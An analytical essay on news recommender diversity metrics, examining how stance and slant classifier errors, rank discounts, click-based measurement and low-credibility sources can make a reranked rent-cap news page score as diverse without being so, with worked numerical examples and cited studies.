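An editor who gives the opposition 15% of a list relies on a classifier, a program that sorts articles into categories, to decide which articles count as opposition. A reranker selects articles whose labels are in short supply instead of sampling at random, and those labels are wrong far more often than the classifier's overall accuracy suggests.

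### What the labels record

A stance label records whether an article supports or opposes a particular measure, such as the rent cap. A slant label places the article on the left, in the centre or on the right. Viewpoint metrics also use labels for frames, tone and party mentions. People can assign all these labels by hand, but a news site needs them within minutes of publication, so it usually uses software.

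For the RADio experiments, Vrijenhoek and colleagues used a language-processing tool called spaCy to find the names of people and organizations in each article. They then searched for similar names in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, to see which belonged to politicians or parties. As described earlier, a person without a matching Wikipedia page counts as a minority voice. Several kinds of error and accident would satisfy this definition:

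| In an article about the rent cap | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A press officer for the landlords' association | Minority voice | Press officers rarely have a page |
| A cabinet minister whose name the reporter garbles | Minority voice | The search fails |
| A property company named after its founder | Minority voice | spaCy mistakes it for a person, and no page matches |
| A tenant from a minority group who shares a name with a footballer | Majority voice | The search finds the footballer |
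| A famous campaigner for minority rights | Majority voice | The campaigner has a page |

A reranker optimized for minority voices would be rewarded as much for an article with the press officer or the garbled name as for one with an immigrant tenant. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the approach "largely oversimplified" and note that they had no correct labels to check the software's output against. Even under this loose definition, most of the MIND articles contained no minority voice.

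### Forty real articles among 135

Rare labels are a problem even for a good classifier. Suppose a pool has 1,000 political articles, and 50 of them hold a minority position. A classifier catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority position | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other articles | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

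The classifier is right about 895 articles, or 89.5%. But only 40 of the 135 articles it flags, or 30%, hold the minority position. If b is the share of articles that hold the position, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on b, the share of articles that hold the position. If half the articles held it, 89% of the flags would be right, but if only 1% did, 7.5% would be. At the original 5%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 articles that don't hold the position for 90% of its flags to be right.

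### Why relevance favours the errors

If a reranker picked flagged articles at random, 30% of its picks would really be minority articles. But the reranker also selects for relevance, and a relevance model trained on clicks from mostly mainstream readers will tend to score minority articles lower. The wrongly flagged articles are mainstream, so this doesn't lower their scores.

Suppose relevance scores follow a normal distribution, minority articles average one standard deviation below the others, and the classifier's errors have nothing to do with relevance. The share of real minority articles then falls as the reranker becomes choosier:

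| Flagged articles under consideration | Minority position | Wrongly flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| More relevant than the average mainstream article | 6.3 | 47.5 | 12% |
| At least one standard deviation above that average | 0.9 | 15.1 | 6% |

The most relevant flagged article actually holds the minority position only about 2% of the time. The flag still helps somewhat, because fewer than 1% of all articles in the bottom row's relevance range hold that position. But a diversity score would count every flagged article as a success.

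The result depends on the assumed gap of one standard deviation. If minority articles were as popular as the others, the share would stay at 30%. Mehrotra and Celis (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, describe the same problem in choosing job candidates. If most members of group A score higher than most members of group B, the top scorers among those the software labels B will mostly belong to A. They show that a selection rule meant to increase fairness can reduce it if the rule ignores errors in the labels.

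The mislabeling problem gets worse when the reranker also ranks articles by the classifier's own score, because of what Smith and Winkler call the optimizer's curse, the overestimate that comes from picking the highest score. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces this bias to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the highest of several noisy estimates is at least as high as the highest of their averages. An article can get a top score for "opposes the rent cap" because it strongly opposes the cap or because the classifier badly misread it, and picking top scores selects both kinds. Developers usually report accuracy on a random sample, which therefore overstates accuracy on the articles readers get. In the worked example, accuracy is 89.5% on the random sample and 6% on the most relevant flagged articles.

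### How accurate the classifiers are

Stance is harder to detect in news articles than in tweets, because reporters hedge, quote both sides and often signal a position only through their choice of sources. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* reports tests on 1,001 Korean analysis and opinion pieces about issues that did not appear in the training data. The three classes (supportive, neutral and oppositional) were nearly equal in size, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 66.1% accuracy when told to reason step by step, and 67.8% when a smaller model first labeled the headline, opening, conclusion and quotations. Even with human labels for those parts, the best system reached only 83.7%. On a German dataset, the best result was 61.4%.

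Results for slant vary with the information the model is given. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort US news and YouTube videos into liberal, neutral and conservative. They compared its labels with ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes, two organizations that judge the slant of news, and, for the videos, with estimates based on sharing patterns on Twitter.

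| What GPT-4o saw | AllSides articles | Ad Fontes articles | YouTube videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 50% | 69% | 64% |
| Title, source and 12 labeled examples | 87% | 87% | 74% |

The frame classifier that Dattawad and colleagues used to steer recommendations was right 67% of the time on articles like those it had trained on, which covered US policy debates, but only 53% of the time on 300 Portuguese news articles. It did especially badly on morality, fairness and quality of life, and those three frames made up 40% of the labels it gave to the Portuguese recommendation data and 53% of those it gave to the Danish data. It labeled only 0.27% of the Danish articles as political, although politics was one of its strongest categories in the US test. The researchers acknowledge that differences in writing style may have affected the classifier.

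Errors also differ by subject and by outlet. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) found that language models tend to label articles about climate change or women's healthcare as Democratic and those about immigration or crime as Republican, whatever the articles argue. A page with one article on climate change and one on immigration would then score as politically balanced even if both took the same party's side. According to the paper, comparing articles about the same event is more informative. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that language models rating news sites tended to wrongly mark right-leaning sites as unreliable and centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) warns that models' judgements of slant need even more careful checking in languages with little training data, such as Bangla, than in English.

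Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 probably do better. How far they can improve depends partly on whether people agree about the right answer. The two Korean annotators had an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.68 to 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Showing that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one article in 200 would require more consistent labels than these.

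### Recognizing the publisher instead of the argument

GPT-4o's jump from 50% to 87% on the AllSides articles came largely from being told who published them. A simple neural network that Haroon and colleagues tested reached 69% when given only the source and 43% when given only the title. One headline reported that Trump had lost ground but was not politically finished. GPT-4o labeled it neutral, then changed the label to liberal when told that the story came from CNN. It also changed its label for a video about whether capitalism is broken from liberal, which the researchers consider correct, to neutral when told that the educational channel TED-Ed had made it. Non-political news stories were also labeled with the slant of their outlets.

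Removing the outlet's name does not solve the problem. For *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with an AllSides rating for each article, and deleted the names of outlets and authors. They trained BERT, an earlier language model from Google, to predict each article's slant. It was right 80% of the time on articles from outlets in its training data. On articles from 12 outlets it had never seen, it was right 37% of the time, worse than the 42% from always guessing the most common label. In a separate test, BERT picked the right outlet out of 73 for 80% of the articles, so it can evidently recognize outlets by their writing.

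Baly and colleagues then trained the model to ignore differences between outlets, which raised its accuracy on unseen outlets to 51%. Adding the Twitter biographies of each outlet's followers raised it to 72%, but those biographies contain no information about the individual article.

In their data, only 1,080 articles (3%) had a different slant from their outlet. A program that gave every article its outlet's rating would be 97% accurate but would mislabel all 1,080. These are the conservative columns in liberal papers and the liberal columns in conservative ones, which a viewpoint reranker most needs to find. The mismatch is more common in other collections. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) uses articles from Fox News, the New York Times and HuffPost, and human annotators rated many articles from each as centrist.

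On an aggregator, a classifier that recognizes outlets makes a viewpoint metric count sources instead, so the same argument in a left-leaning and a right-leaning paper counts as two viewpoints. If a newspaper recommends only its own articles, the classifier would give them all nearly the same slant label. The reranker could then raise the metric almost only by choosing the articles that the classifier found hardest to place.

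### From label errors to diversity scores

Errors can make a one-sided list look diverse before anyone optimizes it. In the Korean test, one version of Gemini labeled 128 of the 323 supportive articles as neutral and 48 as oppositional, which left 147 correct. Apply those rates to a long list that contains nothing but supportive articles:

| | Supportive | Neutral | Oppositional | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
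| True stances | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Predicted stances | 45.5% | 39.6% | 14.9% | 1.45 bits |

The maximum entropy for three classes is 1.58 bits, so a list of articles that all take the same position would score 92% of the maximum. Supportive articles were the hardest for the model to classify, and lists made up of either of the other two classes would show less false diversity.

A reranker can then select articles because of these errors. At the same rates, the model has a 38% chance of labeling at least one of G1, G2 and G3, the three articles supporting the rent cap, as opposing it. In the earlier MMR example, G2 had a relevance of 0.9 and O1, the real opposing article, had 0.6. If the model mislabeled G2, a reranker filling a slot for the opposing side would choose G2 over O1.

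Frame labels have the same weakness. If a classifier is right 53% of the time and its errors fall evenly across the other 14 frames, two articles with the same true frame get different labels about 70% of the time. Dattawad and colleagues used the same predicted frames to choose articles and to score the lists, so some of the "novel" frames readers got were probably old frames with wrong labels.

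No study of news recommenders appears to have measured this effect directly by scoring the same reranked lists with both predicted and correct labels. The closest is the small Korean simulation described earlier, in which the researchers seem to have scored the lists with human-assigned labels. For lists of five, the entropy of political positions was 0.535 without reranking, 0.622 with ordinary MMR and 0.647 with predicted stances. The gain persisted despite the classifier's errors, but it was small. The researchers did not rerank by the correct stances, so the simulation doesn't show how much the errors reduced diversity.

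Fair-ranking research, which aims to give groups of people proportionate places in ranked lists, has traced the effect in full. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested LinkedIn's algorithm for ranking job candidates on lists of chess players, startup founders and horse riders. They guessed ethnicity and gender from names or photographs, reranked the lists using those guesses, and then scored the results with more reliable labels.

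With good labels, the algorithm produced balanced lists. With guessed labels, the chess rankings were much less fair, and one guessing method made them less fair than no reranking. That method had labeled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White, so Hispanic men were less represented than before reranking. Among the founders, all five people the software labeled as Hispanic men were White or Asian. Relevance hardly changed in any of these cases, so a developer who watched only relevance and the label-based fairness score would have seen nothing wrong.

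These lists ranked people and were much longer than a news page, so the effects may not be the same size in news recommendation. The mechanism is the same as in the base-rate example. The label is rare, there are a few labeling errors, and the ranking favors the people who least need the help.

### Probabilities, abstention and human checks

Developers who favour viewpoint labels can reply that a recommender doesn't have to treat a doubtful label as a fact. They can have the classifier report a probability and calibrate it, so that about 30% of the articles given a probability of 30% hold the minority position. The reranker then counts each of these articles as 0.3 of a minority article. To get at least one real minority article on average on a five-slot page, it would need to fill four slots with them, so developers can see how much of the page weak labels take up.

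Calibration must account for how the reranker chooses articles. In the worked example, the correct probability is 30% for flagged articles in general but 6% for the most relevant ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines a similar error in business research, where analysts use a model to choose a policy and then use a model to estimate its benefit. The paper proves that the estimate can be far too high even if the model is accurate and well calibrated and the analysts split their data into separate samples. Of 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*, all but two used the flawed method.

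Mehrotra and Celis therefore condition each probability on the item's relevance score as well as its label. Their algorithm keeps the expected count for each group close to the target, and in their experiments it produced fairer selections than methods that ignored the errors. However, their guarantee is useful only for long lists. With two groups, the bound on the chance of failure is 8 × exp(−δ²n/3) for a list of n articles, where δ sets the tolerance. For five articles, this exceeds 1 at any tolerance, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee counts within about 20% of the list's length with 95% confidence, the list must have about 1,500 articles.

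Readers who return every day might still get the right mix over several months, even if a single page misses it. Ghosh and colleagues consider fairness on average acceptable when little is at stake, as in online dating, but not in hiring. Editors would have to decide whether it is acceptable for a page about an election.

The probabilities also need constant updating. If 5% of articles on housing express a minority view but only 1% of articles on a new issue do, a flag from the same classifier is correct 30% of the time on housing and 7.5% of the time on the new issue. Someone has to label a sample of articles on the new issue to find that out.

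Abstention means that the classifier withholds a label when its confidence is low. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate from 10% to 1% but catches only 40% of the minority articles. The classifier then flags about 30 articles, and 68% of them are minority articles. Among the most relevant articles, under the same assumptions as before, that share rises from 6% to 23%. But 30 of the 50 minority articles never get a label, and these are likely to be the hedged or unusual ones that are hard to classify.

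Human checks are more useful for a news site than for most other recommenders, because each article needs only one check, however many readers see it. A site that publishes 200 political articles a day, with the same classifier and the same 5% minority share, would flag 27 of them. At four minutes each, an editor could read all 27 in under two hours and confirm the eight that were flagged correctly. Finding the two that the classifier missed would take much longer, because they are among the 173 unflagged articles.

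Editors can also judge less well when they see the model's answer first. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) notes that human verification can improve a language model's labels, though not consistently, and examines how the model's explanations affect people's confidence and their reliance on the model. An editor who labels each article before seeing the model's answer avoids that influence but has to label every article by hand.

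## Rank discounts and what readers see

A diversity score can fail to reflect what readers see even when every label is correct, because few readers look at every article on a page. Rank discounts give lower slots less weight based on estimates of attention, and a reranker that optimizes a discounted score can exploit any error in those estimates.

### Two common weights

The two usual weights for an article are 1/rank and 1/log₂(rank + 1). To find a group's share of a list, the software adds up the weights of its articles and divides by the total for the list. On a five-slot page, the slots carry these shares:

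| Weight | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1/log₂(rank + 1) | 33.9% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 14.6% | 13.1% |
| 1/rank | 43.8% | 21.9% | 14.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) interprets a position's weight as the fraction of users who examine it. A weight of 1/rank then means that everyone looks at the first article, half of readers look at the second, and a fifth look at the fifth. With the logarithmic weight, 63% look at the second and 39% look at the fifth.

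Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose 1/rank as the discount for the RADio metrics because news readers interact with only a small part of a long feed, whereas people searching for something specific are more willing to scroll. The discount can change how recommenders compare. On MIND, the neural model LSTUR and the most-popular list had similar fragmentation scores without the discount, but adding it raised LSTUR's scores and barely changed those of the most-popular list.

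Rank discounts can also be applied to distance metrics. *Contextual Hybrid Session-based News Recommendation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) adds the logarithmic weight to ILD, and a second discount within each pair of articles. The second discount gives an article's distance from those above it more weight than its distance from those below, which the reader has yet to see.

### One opposing article at the top

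Suppose a page has five articles about the rent cap, and the target is an equal split between articles for and against it. The table shows the square root of the JS divergence from the target for three orderings of the page. Lower values are closer to the target.

| Order | Share against, 1/rank | Divergence, no discount | Divergence, logarithmic | Divergence, 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, for, for, for, for | 44% | 0.27 | 0.14 | **0.05** |
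| For, against, for, against, for | 33% | **0.09** | **0.12** | 0.15 |
| For, for, for, for, against | 9% | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

With 1/rank weights, one opposing article placed above four similar ones counts as 44% of the page, although it fills 20% of the slots. That page scores better than one with two opposing articles. With logarithmic weights, the top article counts as 34%, and the page with two opposing articles scores slightly better.

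The steeper discount also removes most of the incentive to add a second opposing article. Without a discount, the second article lowers the divergence by 0.18. With 1/rank weights and an opposing article already on top, putting another in the last slot lowers it by only 0.03. A reranker that gives relevance even modest weight will therefore include only one opposing article.

This applies to rerankers that can choose the order freely. A greedy reranker usually starts with the most relevant article, which in this example supports the cap. If it then followed the 1/rank target alone, it would add three opposing articles before another supportive one, because it takes the next three slots to balance the first.

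In longer lists, the top slot carries more weight relative to its share of the slots. In a list of twenty, the first article fills 5% of the slots but carries 28% of the weight under 1/rank weighting and 14% under logarithmic weighting.

Defenders of the discount can reply that 44% may be a fair estimate because the top article gets the most attention, but the figure is an average over readers. If readers start at the top and stop at some point, as the 1/rank weights imply, half of them see only the first article. On the page with the lowest divergence, those readers see only an argument against the cap. No order can show both sides to more than half of the readers, since the second side can appear no earlier than the second slot. With logarithmic weights, the limit is 63%. A weighted share close to 50% is therefore a poor guide to how many readers saw both sides.

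### Diverse articles at the bottom

Metrics without a rank discount can be gamed in the opposite way. Topic entropy, Gini, ordinary ILD and unweighted divergence give a page the same score in any order, so a recommender can meet its diversity target by putting the articles that add diversity in slots few readers reach. This can happen unintentionally if a reranker chooses a balanced set and the site then sorts it by predicted clicks, which moves the articles readers are least likely to open to the end.

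The target used by Heitz and colleagues requires three opposition articles in a list of twenty, in any position. A list with those articles in the first three slots and a list with them in the last three both match the target exactly, but under 1/rank weights the articles carry 51% of the total weight in the first list and 4% in the second.

Ge, Jannach and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of the Placement of Diverse Items in Recommendation Lists*, tested whether people notice the difference. They showed 52 computer science students and researchers lists of twelve films, three of which included four films from other genres. Participants rated how diversified each list seemed, and the researchers ranked each person's ratings from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest):

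| Place of the four different films | Average rank for perceived diversity |
|---|---|
| Together at the bottom | 3.13 |
| Spread through the list | 2.64 |
| No different films | 2.56 |
| Together in the middle | 1.68 |

People judged the list with different films in the middle to be less diverse than the list with none. Ge and colleagues suggest that some participants stopped reading when they reached the unfamiliar block.

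The high score for the bottom position is only weak evidence against rank discounts. Participants had to rate every list under supervision, so they had more reason to reach the end than someone glancing at a news app. Each placement also used a different main genre, with action films for the bottom and romances for the middle, so the genres may explain part of the difference. The results do suggest that perceived diversity is a poor guide to exposure, because items that readers would ordinarily never reach can make a list seem diverse.

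### How people read a page

Any discounted score depends on a model of browsing. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that measuring exposure requires knowing how people move through a particular layout, and *Equity of Attention* (2018) says that the weights depend on the platform. The 2018 paper considers geometric weights, where each slot gets a fixed fraction of the weight of the one above, and an extreme case in which the first item gets all the attention. On a five-item page, an opposing article in the first slot counts as 20% of the page if all slots have equal weight, 52% if each slot gets half the weight of the one above, and 100% if the first item gets all the attention.

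A news page is rarely a plain list. *NewsHomepages* (2025) describes how the layout of a homepage signals importance and guides attention. In *DebiasedRec* (2021), clicks on news depended on both an item's display size and its position, and the two effects interacted. A large picture in the third slot might therefore draw more readers than a line of text in the second. In *What Drives Readership?* (2021), Lacic, Fadljevic and colleagues found that readers of the Austrian news site DiePresse were most likely to see recommendations on desktop computers and most likely to interact with them on phones.

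Editors' choices can also push the whole recommended list down the page. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) studies the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, where editors fill the first four places on the mobile front page by hand. The algorithm's first choice is at best the fifth article readers reach. If five recommended articles fill places five to nine and each is weighted by 1/rank, the first carries 27% of their total weight when rank is counted from the top of the page, compared with 44% when it is counted from the top of the recommended list.

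Developers can use their own logs to estimate how much attention each position gets, instead of assuming a discount curve. *Managing Diversity in Airbnb Search* (2020) describes a diversity metric for accommodation listings with a discount fitted to the click-through rate at each position (the share of displays that led to a click). These rates fell roughly logarithmically with position.

A rank-discount curve fitted to click-through rates mixes attention with relevance, because sites put their most clickable items first. Suppose everyone looks at slot 1 and 80% look at slot 2, but readers open 10% of the articles they notice in slot 1 and only 5% of those they notice in slot 2. The click-through rates are 10% and 4%, so a developer would conclude that slot 2 gets 40% as much attention as slot 1, half the true figure. Showing items in random order removes this bias. In *A Study of Position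 Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) shuffled some of the ten million recommendations they delivered to users of a digital library and a reference manager, and found a strong relationship between an item's rank and whether users clicked on it. Their items were academic papers, which people probably browse differently from news.

Even a well-estimated curve describes only how readers behaved on the pages where the developer measured it. If a reranker starts putting unwanted articles in the first slot to gain that slot's 44% weight, readers may learn to skip the slot. This is close to Goodhart's original point, because rank predicts attention only while the site orders its pages in the usual way.

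### An audit of a news app

Readers also find articles without using the recommended list. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, measured how often this happens in a mobile news app, using logs from January to June 2026 that covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. Park compared readers' stated interests, the app's recommendations and the articles readers opened.

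For 11,440 of the clicks, the reader had a recommendation list from the same day, and the clicked article was on that list 11.29% of the time. Park calculated that the article would have appeared 9.13% of the time on a list of the same length drawn at random from all the articles the app recommended to anyone that day. The difference is 2.16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 4.37, so the lists matched readers' clicks slightly better than chance. The top five places contained the clicked article 4.99% of the time, compared with an expected 3.41%. This gap is smaller in percentage points but larger in relative terms, at 1.47 times the expected rate compared with 1.24 times for the whole list.

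Most clicks came from other parts of the app:

| Where the reader opened the article | Share of clicks | Article was on that day's list |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sections | 65.4% | 10.05% |
| Category pages | 14.0% | 17.93% |
| Home feed | 9.3% | 12.19% |
| Newsroom pages | 7.0% | 9.05% |
| Article pages | 4.1% | 8.10% |

These routes account for all but 15 of the 17,232 clicks that Park could match to article data. Notifications and search therefore led to almost none of these clicks, though they may matter more in other apps. Even with a good rank discount, a diversity score for the recommended lists would have covered only a small part of what readers opened.

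The lists also looked much more diverse than the clicks. The largest category made up 37% of all recommended items and 69% of all clicks. Part of that gap arises because readers click on few articles, and someone who opens three can cover at most three categories. To remove this effect, Park repeatedly drew a random sample of each reader's recommendations, equal in number to the reader's clicks, and compared it with the clicks. Before matching, the average gap per reader in normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.288. After matching, it was 0.032 for readers with at least five clicks and 0.010 for those with at least ten.

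Among the 251 readers with the fullest records, clicks were still more concentrated by category than the matched recommendations, scoring 0.082 higher on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared category shares. This is about the difference between splitting reading equally between two categories (0.50) and splitting it 70 to 30 (0.58).

The entropy formula helps explain why the two measures disagree. Park divides each reader's entropy by the maximum possible for the categories in that reader's sample. Someone who clicks equally on two categories therefore scores 1, the same as someone who clicks equally on ten, while their HHI scores are 0.50 and 0.10. A platform that reported only the normalized entropy could conclude that readers' clicks were almost as varied as its recommendations.

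Park's audit covers categories and publishers but has no labels for viewpoint, so it cannot show whether readers who opened articles on housing met more than one position on a rent cap. It covers a single app with fairly few users, and the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The logs do not record whether a recommended article appeared on a reader's screen, or whether the app produced the day's list before or after the click. The figures therefore can't establish that the recommendations caused any of the clicks.

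### Articles that readers pass over

Readers may notice an opposing article and not open it. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) compared the links Google Search showed people with the links they selected around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. According to Northeastern University, where some of the researchers work, the study covered 102,114 results for 275 participants in 2018 and 226,035 results for 418 participants in 2020. Political leaning had a small and inconsistent relationship with how many partisan and unreliable sources people were shown, but a more consistent relationship with the results they chose to follow.

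An earlier study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) also found that individual choice mattered more than algorithmic filtering in whether people encountered opposing views. Quartz noted that the researchers worked at Facebook. Neither study involved a publisher's recommender. Search users often know which site they want, so some of their choices may reflect habit more than a wish to avoid the other side.

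If news readers behave similarly, an opposing article in the top slot gets much less reading than the rank discount implies. Suppose readers who notice an article are a third as likely to read it if it opposes their view. With 1/rank weights, an opposing article ranked above four supportive ones then gets 21% of the reading instead of 44%, which is about the share it would get if all five were read equally.

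That is a failure under the deliberative model of democracy but acceptable under the liberal one.

### Measuring impressions or clicks

A site can measure impressions instead of assuming attention, counting an article only when it appears on a reader's screen. Holzleitner and colleagues did this at Aftenposten in a 34-day experiment with about 58,000 subscribers. Half got the usual ranking, based on popularity, recency and past clicks. For the other half, a personal relevance score determined 20% of each article's ranking.

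| Measure | Usual ranking | Partly personalized |
|---|---|---|
| Section Gini, impressions | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Section Gini, clicks | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Impressions per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |

Personalization spread impressions more evenly over the newspaper's sections, but the spread of clicks changed less than a third as much. A publisher that tracked only impressions would have overestimated how much reading habits changed. In both groups, clicks were also spread more evenly than impressions, whereas in Park's app the recommendations were more varied than what users read. Neither pattern is therefore a general rule for estimating what people read from what they are shown.

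Impressions per reader fell by 12% because people scrolled less, a drop that an assumed discount curve would have missed. The measurements are also incomplete, since the researchers excluded articles that editors placed by hand and those that nobody clicked. An impression shows only that an article was on the screen. A recommender rewarded for diverse impressions could place opposing articles where readers scroll past them quickly, and these would count toward its score as much as articles that readers stopped to consider.

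Clicks are better evidence of interest, but they miss people who read a headline and move on. *Factuality Checking in News Headlines with Eye Tracking* (2020) notes that headlines alone often form a reader's first impression, especially on phones. Its researchers tracked the eyes of 55 people reading 108 headlines. Eye tracking measures attention far more directly than clicks do, but it isn't practical for a whole readership. A click also doesn't show that anyone read the article. Holzleitner and colleagues counted a click as cancelled if the reader scrolled through less than 10% of the article or left within five seconds. Only 1.5% of clicks were cancelled, and on average readers got through about half of an article.

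Optimizing the diversity of clicks creates new ways to raise the score. Suppose a page has four articles supporting a rent cap, each opened by 10% of readers, and one opposing it, opened by 2%. The opposing article gets 5% of the clicks. If the site replaces two of the supportive articles with a recipe and a forecast, the opposing article's share of clicks on rent-cap articles rises to 9%, although still only 2% of readers open it.

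Alternatively, the site could choose an opposing article with a more provocative headline. If 12% of readers open it, its share rises to 23%. Holzleitner and colleagues report that Iizuka and colleagues (2021) studied a Japanese news app and found that low-quality articles often had high click-through rates, but that readers finished them less often than high-quality ones. A recommender that optimizes click diversity would therefore tend to represent each side of a debate with the article that attracts the most clicks, even if another makes a better case.

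## Low-credibility and hyperpartisan sources

The most-clicked article on one side of a debate may come from an outlet that regularly publishes false stories. None of the diversity metrics described so far includes a term for accuracy, so a reranker can recommend less accurate articles without any change in its diversity score. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) treats accuracy and diversity as separate values.

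Independent raters call an outlet low-credibility if it repeatedly publishes false or misleading material. A hyperpartisan outlet covers almost everything from one political side, whether or not its facts are right. Greater source variety often comes with more partisan news. Research cited in the same paper found that social media users read a wider range of news sources than non-users, but also more news from partisan sources.

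### Two articles against the rent cap

In the rent-cap pool, O1 makes a serious case against the cap, and Z claims that the cap is a secret plan to seize homes. A stance classifier could easily label both "against". Swapping one for the other would then not change the coverage count, the stance entropy or the divergence from any stance target, so the reranker would choose between them on relevance alone.

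Suppose the highest relevance scores are 0.95 for G1, 0.9 for G2, 0.85 for G3, 0.8 for the football report, 0.75 for the forecast, 0.7 for Z and 0.6 for O1. Without a reranker, Z misses the five-slot page. If an editor then requires at least one article against the cap, Z replaces the forecast, so the diversity rule has added a conspiracy theory to the page. Raising λ doesn't help, because Z and O1 earn the same diversity credit and Z's higher relevance score keeps it ahead at every λ below 1. Measuring diversity by text distance is no safer, because ILD rewards extremes.

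A news site's popularity is a poor guide to its reliability. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2020) compared the web traffic of 6,890 Americans with reliability scores from NewsGuard, whose journalists and editors rate news sites. The correlation between a site's number of visitors and its reliability was 0.03.

### When one side has few serious articles

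A reranker may also have no better article to choose. Suppose an aggregator has 50 articles on the rent cap, 40 for it and 10 against. Low-credibility outlets wrote two of the 40 and six of the 10. The table shows what a list of ten would contain under three targets:

| Target | Articles against the cap | Low-credibility articles, if picked at random within each side | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
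| Reflective | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Equal | 5 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Inverse | 8 | 4.9 | 4 |

Moving from a reflective to an equal target doubles the expected number of low-credibility articles. Even a reranker that always ranked serious articles first would have to include one low-credibility article, because the pool has only four serious articles, fewer than the cap.

The effect reverses when low-credibility outlets write for the side with more articles. If they had written 24 of the 40 articles for the cap and none of those against it, the reflective list would contain 4.8 of their articles on average and the equal list 3. An equal quota can therefore raise or lower quality, depending on which side the low-credibility outlets write for.

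In the United States, low-credibility news has skewed heavily toward conservative audiences. Bhadani and colleagues found that sites with mostly Republican visitors were especially likely to have low reliability. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that 97% of the widely posted political news links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false reached more conservatives than liberals, although such links were a very small share of the total. Audiences are only a rough guide to what an article argues, but an aggregator that filled equal left and right quotas from everything available in 2020 would probably have found more low-rated outlets on the right.

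A newspaper that recommends only its own articles has a milder problem, because its editors approved all of them. If it has few articles with opposing views, its recommender may fill the diversity quota with weaker opinion pieces.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The best evidence on feeds and source quality comes from experiments that academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran with consenting users around the 2020 US election. None of them optimized a diversity metric, so they test for Goodhart effects only indirectly. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Another experiment hid reshared posts. In a third, with 23,377 participants, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues demoted posts from all friends, Pages and groups that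 shared a user's predicted political leaning (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

The table combines their Facebook results with figures from Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. A "cross-cutting" source leans the opposite way from the user. Entropy is calculated over the three kinds of source, so its maximum is 1.58 bits.

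| Feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | Neither | Entropy | Change in content from untrustworthy sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | 1.46 bits | – |
| Newest first | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% | 1.49 bits | +69% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 1.48 bits | −31% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% | 1.58 bits | −28% |

Entropy rose in all three experiments, but untrustworthy content rose in one and fell in the other two, so nobody could tell from the entropy scores alone which feed had more of it. The starting levels of untrustworthy content also differ (2.6% of the feed in the first two experiments and 0.76% in the last), probably because the researchers counted it differently. On Instagram, the newest-first feed raised untrustworthy content by 22% from a base of 1.3%, a change that Iyer describes as not statistically significant.

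The newest-first feed probably looked worse partly because Facebook's own ranking was showing unusually little untrustworthy news at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment, some of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using a separate Meta dataset, they estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) studied 1.3 million US desktop users and found that one of these changes reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their traffic from month to month.

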